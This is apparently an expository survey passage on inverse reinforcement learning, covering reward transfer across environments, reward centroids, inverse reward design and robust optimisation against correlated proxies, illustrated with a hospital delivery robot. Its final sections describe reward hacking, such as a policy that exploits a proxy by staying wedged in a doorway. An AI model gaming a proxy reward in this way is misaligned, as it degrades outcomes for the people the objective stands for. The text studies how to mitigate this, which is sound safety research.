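They measured both parts on artificial data and on three real datasets of joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot answers. The total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. A reward model can ignore extra features, so with an ideal fit, adding them can't raise its total error on the pooled preferences. The increase beyond the intermediate number must therefore come from how the models were fitted or from limits on the rewards they could use. The result is better evidence that adding features brings diminishing returns than that a developer should remove some.

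Keeping a separate weight vector for each person removes the contradiction, since the porter, the nurse and the patient are each consistent, but the hospital still has to choose one route. Wojtowicz and colleagues choose by adding people's weight vectors, which takes account of how strongly each person feels. With equal weights of 1, the three routes tie at 3. If the porter cares twice as much as the others, X scores 5, Y scores 4 and Z scores 3, whereas majority votes would still produce a cycle. But the length of a weight vector inferred from comparisons also reflects how consistently a person answers, so a porter who answers consistently would count for more than a nurse who cares just as much but sometimes wavers.

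## Using the learned weights in a new environment

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers a policy that imitates the expert in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. It doesn't cover the learned weights, or a new policy that optimises the reward they define in another environment. If a hospital copies the weights to a second building, where the robot must plan new routes, the weights need to be right.

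Suppose the porter demonstrates in a building where emptier corridors are always faster, so both features have the same value in every state. Every policy then has feature expectations of the form (m, m) and is worth m(w₁ + w₂), so the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) fit the porter's behaviour equally well. A second building offers route X, with feature totals (8, 1), and route Y, with feature totals (1, 8). If the porter's true weights are (1, 0), X is worth 8 and Y is worth 1. A robot that learned (0, 1) takes Y and loses 7, even if it imitated the porter perfectly in the first building. More demonstrations in the first building would not have helped, because no policy's value there depends on how the weight is split between the two features.

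### When inferred rewards transfer

For general rewards, the main obstacle is potential shaping. A shaping term cancels only under the transition probabilities it was built for, so an error that is harmless in one environment can change the best policy in another. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 that a learned reward is guaranteed to work under new transition probabilities and safety constraints only if it equals the true reward up to an added constant. Rolland and colleagues' rank condition tests whether two experts in different environments are enough to determine the reward up to such a constant.

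The rank condition assumes that the learner knows both experts' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that a learner with only approximate knowledge can infer the opposite of the true preference even when the condition holds. In the paper's example, an agent moves between two rooms and receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the second. In one environment, it lands in the first room 75% of the time whatever it does. In the other, it lands there 25% of the time, except that one action in the first room raises this chance slightly. The experts' choices hardly matter, so they act almost at random, and a penalty of 1 for being in the second room explains their behaviour nearly as well as the true reward. The rank condition holds however small the effect of that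 one action is.

In a third environment, the agent can choose to stay in the second room or leave. If it optimised the learned penalty, it would leave whenever it could. With γ = 0.9 and no bonus for randomness, its discounted return under the true reward would be about 5 on average, when 9.5 was available.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. The rewards that one environment can't distinguish from the true one form a flat surface, like a plane. Demonstrations from two environments place the learned reward close to both surfaces. If the surfaces cross at a wide angle, few rewards are close to both, but if they are nearly parallel, some rewards far from the truth are close to both. Adding a constant is undetectable in every environment, so the smallest angle is always zero and the second smallest, θ₂, is the one that matters. If each expert is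 within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

```
ε̂ / ( c · sin²(θ₂ / 2) )
```

where c depends on the problem and on the bonus for randomness. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound four times as large.

The bound is far too loose to use as a forecast. With γ = 0.9, rewards no larger than 1 and a randomness bonus of strength 1, 1/c includes a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. However, the angle correctly predicted the direction of the effect in a simulated grid where wind sometimes pushed the agent an extra step. The learner saw one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind, and was then tested in a south wind and with the actions rearranged. The learned reward transferred better when stronger winds made the two training environments more different.

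Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour could guarantee a small loss for weights learned from a single expert only in environments similar to the original. More demonstrations reduce one part of the loss, but another part depends on how much the new environment differs from the original.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

CRED designs environments to make comparisons more informative, and a learner can choose environments for demonstrations in a similar way. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies this for linear rewards. For each available environment, the learner calculates how much the best policy would change if the weights moved in a given direction. In the porter's first building, moving the weights from (1, 0) towards (0, 1) doesn't change the best policy, so demonstrations there provide no information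 about that direction. The learner first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then requests each demonstration in the environment expected to add the most new information.

Villin and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the loss in any new environment is of the order

```
C / (number of demonstrations)  +  g · B²
```

C depends on the problem, and B is the maximum length of the weight vector. g measures how strongly the best policy in the new environment depends on weight directions that no training environment reveals. Routes X and Y differ by (7, −7), which lies entirely in such a direction. Only a different set of training environments can reduce the second term.

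In one experiment, the learner had ten randomly generated environments, each with 20 states and five actions, and received 100 demonstrations. The researchers then tested it in 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training set. In one, the environments differ from each other by similar amounts, and in the other, some are much more alike than others.

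| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Choose informative environments from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Cycle first, then choose | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Cycle throughout | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Infer a reward from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copy actions from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

When the learner trained in only one environment, the inferred reward transferred worse than copied actions, even though better transfer than a policy is the usual argument for inferring a reward. The reward transferred better only when the learner saw the same person pursue the same goals in several environments with different transition probabilities. Choosing those environments carefully mattered most when some were nearly identical.

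In a second experiment with 100 mazes, a learner that chose its mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100 demonstrations. The learner often chose mazes with no route to any goal, where the expert's random wandering showed that no reachable cell was better than another.

These experiments used a separate indicator feature for every state and action, so they don't show how much a short list of features would help. The experts were simulated and followed the learner's model of noisy behaviour exactly.

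### Acting on the centroid

Often nobody can provide demonstrations in a second environment, and the learner has to act on an ambiguous set of rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, distinguish three responses. The learner can pick any reward that fits, minimise the largest loss across the feasible rewards, or minimise the average loss across them.

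Suppose the second building also has a route Z, with totals (4, 4), and the robot must commit to one route. If the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, the options compare as follows:

| Route | Features | Value under the average weights, (0.5, 0.5) | Lowest possible value | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (8, 1) | 4.5 | 1 | 7 |
| Y | (1, 8) | 4.5 | 1 | 7 |
| Z | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

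A learner that picks any reward that fits the data may choose X or Y with complete confidence. A learner that minimises the average loss is indifferent between X and Y, and one that minimises the largest loss chooses Z.

Minimising the average loss amounts to planning with the average reward, as Ramachandran and Amir had found for Bayesian learners. Lazzati and Metelli call this average the centroid. The feasible set is unbounded, so the learner has to average over a bounded part of it, and the centroid depends on which part. The usual choice is a box in which every reward lies between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli showed that this box favours some policies before the learner sees any demonstrations, because those policies are optimal in a larger part of it. Their alternative limits the values that rewards lead to, not the rewards themselves, and makes each deterministic policy optimal in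 an equal share of the set.

The centroid then has a simple formula. For an expert who always acts optimally, it assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's action in each state the expert visited and 0 to any other action in that state. For a maximum-entropy expert, it is log π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. The learner can estimate this reward from demonstrations alone, and planning with it in the original environment recovers optimal behaviour.

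In a new environment, the centroid policy mostly repeats what the expert did. Lazzati and Metelli demonstrated this on a 10 by 10 grid, using a new environment that reversed the direction of every arrow action. The expert had moved right for a few steps and stopped. The centroid policy favored the same actions in the same cells, although "right" now moved the agent left. An expert trying to reach a place on the right would have chosen "left" instead.

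This follows from giving every state and action a separate reward. When the learner averages over every reward function that fits the demonstrations, only the demonstrated actions stand out. Using a short list of features adds information, because a weight learned in one place applies in others. Even then, the average can be a set of weights that nobody has. In the two-building example, (0.5, 0.5) makes X and Y equally good, but a porter with weights (1, 0) cares a great deal which one the robot takes.

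### Inverse reward design

Designers sometimes write the weights themselves, but a designer who tests them in only one environment can miss the same ambiguity. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat written weights as evidence about what the designer wants, and only in the environment the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write weights that produce good behaviour there:

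```
P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp( β w · μ̃ )
```

Here w is the designer's true weight vector and w̃ is the one they wrote, called the proxy. The vector μ̃ gives the feature expectations the robot would reach by optimising w̃ in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability for every possible w. For example, a designer might write (0, 1) for the porter's first building. The robot would have behaved the same way there with (1, 0), so with an even prior it considers both equally likely to be the true weights.

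For the exact calculation, the robot must work out how it would have behaved under every proxy the designer might have written. An approximation that needs less computation treats the proxy as β demonstrations with feature totals μ̃ and applies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Under this approximation, written weights provide about as much information as demonstrations of the behaviour they lead to.

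Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map had only dirt, grass and a target, while 5% of each test map was lava. In one version, the robot had a lava feature, but the designer had never needed to give it a sensible weight. In another, two sensors indicated the same terrain throughout training, but at test time lava produced readings like the target's on one sensor and like grass on the other. The two sensors pose the same problem as the delivery robot's features X and Y.

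In both versions, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. The same was true in a harder version with no lava feature. In that version, each cell gave 50 noisy measurements, and the designer had fitted weights to examples of safe terrain. All methods did worse when the designer put the weights on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

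A robot that maximises its expected reward behaves as if the average weights were certain, so uncertainty alone would not have kept the robots out of the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore drew several weight vectors from the robot's belief and had it plan for the worst of them. In the second building, this rule selects Z, whose lowest value is 4.

The rule's choice depends on the reference point from which the features are measured. If the designer measures them relative to Y, the totals become (7, −7) for X, (0, 0) for Y and (3, −4) for Z. The lowest values are now −7, 0 and −4, so the robot picks Y, although the routes haven't changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. Measuring from the average feature totals in training worked best in Lavaland, where the robot could usually find a path similar to one from training. In the porter's case, the robot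 would pick Z again, because the average training totals are equal on both features and subtracting them reduces every route's value by the same amount.

Planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even things the designer would have liked, such as a giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They expect robots will need to ask follow-up questions. They tested only simulated designers, who made random mistakes, whereas a real designer might make the same mistake repeatedly. The true reward must also be among those the robot considers, but *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that it need not be one the designer could have written. A designer can therefore set two weights while the robot considers rewards with more features.

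A designer can also write separate weights for each training environment, as in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which treats each set as independent evidence about the same true weights. If the designer wrote (0, 1) for the first building and (1, 0) for the second, the robot would not have to average the two, because (0, 1) fits almost any split of the weight, while (1, 0) makes sense only if time matters more.

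### Why a correlated proxy can fail

A designer might check the learned weights by measuring how well the reward they produce correlates with the true reward on ordinary behaviour. A high correlation is reassuring if the robot keeps behaving as before, but optimising the learned reward can take it to situations that contributed little to the correlation.

Suppose the learned and true rewards are equal in 99.9% of a robot's steps, with both at 0 in half of those steps and 1 in the other half. In the remaining 0.1%, the robot is wedged in a doorway, where the learned reward is 2 and the true reward is −5. The correlation over all steps is 0.91, and it would have been 1 if the robot had never visited the doorway. If the robot can stay in the doorway, the policy that maximises the learned reward keeps it there at every step, and the average true reward falls from about 0.49 per step to −5.

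In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues measured the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward while the robot follows an ordinary reference policy. They defined reward hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy. Their method, ORPO, rewards the robot for a high proxy score but penalises it for visiting situations more or less often than the reference policy does.

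Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead maximise the true reward that the robot would get in the worst case, over all rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. They rescale rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. A policy's worst-case reward is then

```
r · P  −  √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)
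```

P is the policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy's. For each situation, the ratio is how often the policy visits it divided by how often the reference policy does. χ² is the average of (ratio − 1)² over the reference policy's steps. For the robot that stays in the doorway, the ratio is 1,000 in that situation and 0 elsewhere, so χ² is 999. The formula gives a worst case of −10.4, which is exactly that policy's true reward on this scale. The reference policy scores 0, so it is the better choice.

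The set of all correlated rewards includes many that no person would hold. When the features are known, Liu and colleagues restrict the set to weighted sums. The worst-case problem becomes

```
max over policies π   min over weights w   of   w · μ(π)
```

Here μ(π) gives the average features per step, which are the feature expectations multiplied by 1 − γ. The weights must be nonnegative, and the reward they produce must have correlation r with the proxy. This resembles Syed and Schapire's game, except that the opponent's weights must satisfy this correlation constraint.

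### What robustness achieved and what it cost

Liu and colleagues trained robust policies in five simulated tasks. In Traffic, the proxy used average speed where the true reward used commuting time. In Pandemic, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. The table compares the two robust methods with ORPO, with the reference policy at 0:

| Task and method | True reward | Proxy reward | Worst correlated linear reward |
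|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, ORPO | 16.9 | 3.4 | −0.69 |
| Traffic, robust | 12.7 | 3.6 | −0.06 |
| Traffic, robust with linear rewards | 16.5 | 2.4 | 0.20 |
| Pandemic, ORPO | −1.0 | 1.8 | −2.41 |
| Pandemic, robust | 1.3 | 1.3 | −1.11 |
| Pandemic, robust with linear rewards | 3.7 | 7.6 | 0.65 |

ORPO's policy in Pandemic showed reward hacking, since it raised the proxy reward but did worse than the reference policy on the true reward. Both robust methods avoided this. The linear version did best on the true reward in Pandemic and nearly matched ORPO in Traffic. Part of the improvement came from better estimates of how often each policy visits each situation. When ORPO used similar estimates, its true reward rose to 1.2 in Pandemic but fell to 10.3 in Traffic.

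The linear version's protection depended on its feature list. When Liu and colleagues let the opponent use the true reward's features, including commuting time and political cost, the linear version's worst-case score fell from 0.20 to −0.12 in Traffic and from 0.65 to −0.17 in Pandemic. The general version's scores stayed the same.

The general version's worst case in Traffic across all correlated rewards, linear or not, was −268, compared with about −19,600 for ORPO. That is a large improvement, but the reference policy scores 0 by definition, so training failed to find the safest policy. A hospital that cared only about the worst case would have done better to keep its robot on the reference policy.

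None of the experiments used an exactly correct proxy, so the reward lost to unnecessary caution has to be estimated. If the proxy had been correct, each policy's proxy reward would have been its true reward. By that measure, the linear version would have given up about 30% of ORPO's gain in Traffic. The general version would have given up a similar share in Pandemic and in a tomato-watering task, but nothing in Traffic. On the actual true rewards, the general version gained 25% less than ORPO in Traffic, 27% less in the tomato task and 35% less in a chatbot task. ORPO is also cautious, so these figures don't include all the reward lost compared with simply maximising a correct proxy.

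The results also depend heavily on r, which the designer has to supply. Liu and colleagues tried nine values between 0.1 and 0.9. In Traffic, the general version beat the reference policy on the true reward only at 0.3 and 0.4. In the tomato task, it did so at values from 0.2 to 0.6, but at 0.1 or 0.9 it lost over 90% of the reference policy's reward. A low r allows implausible rewards into the set, while a high r means relying too much on the proxy. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample of ordinary situations labeled with the true reward, or training a policy that does reasonably well across a range of r values.
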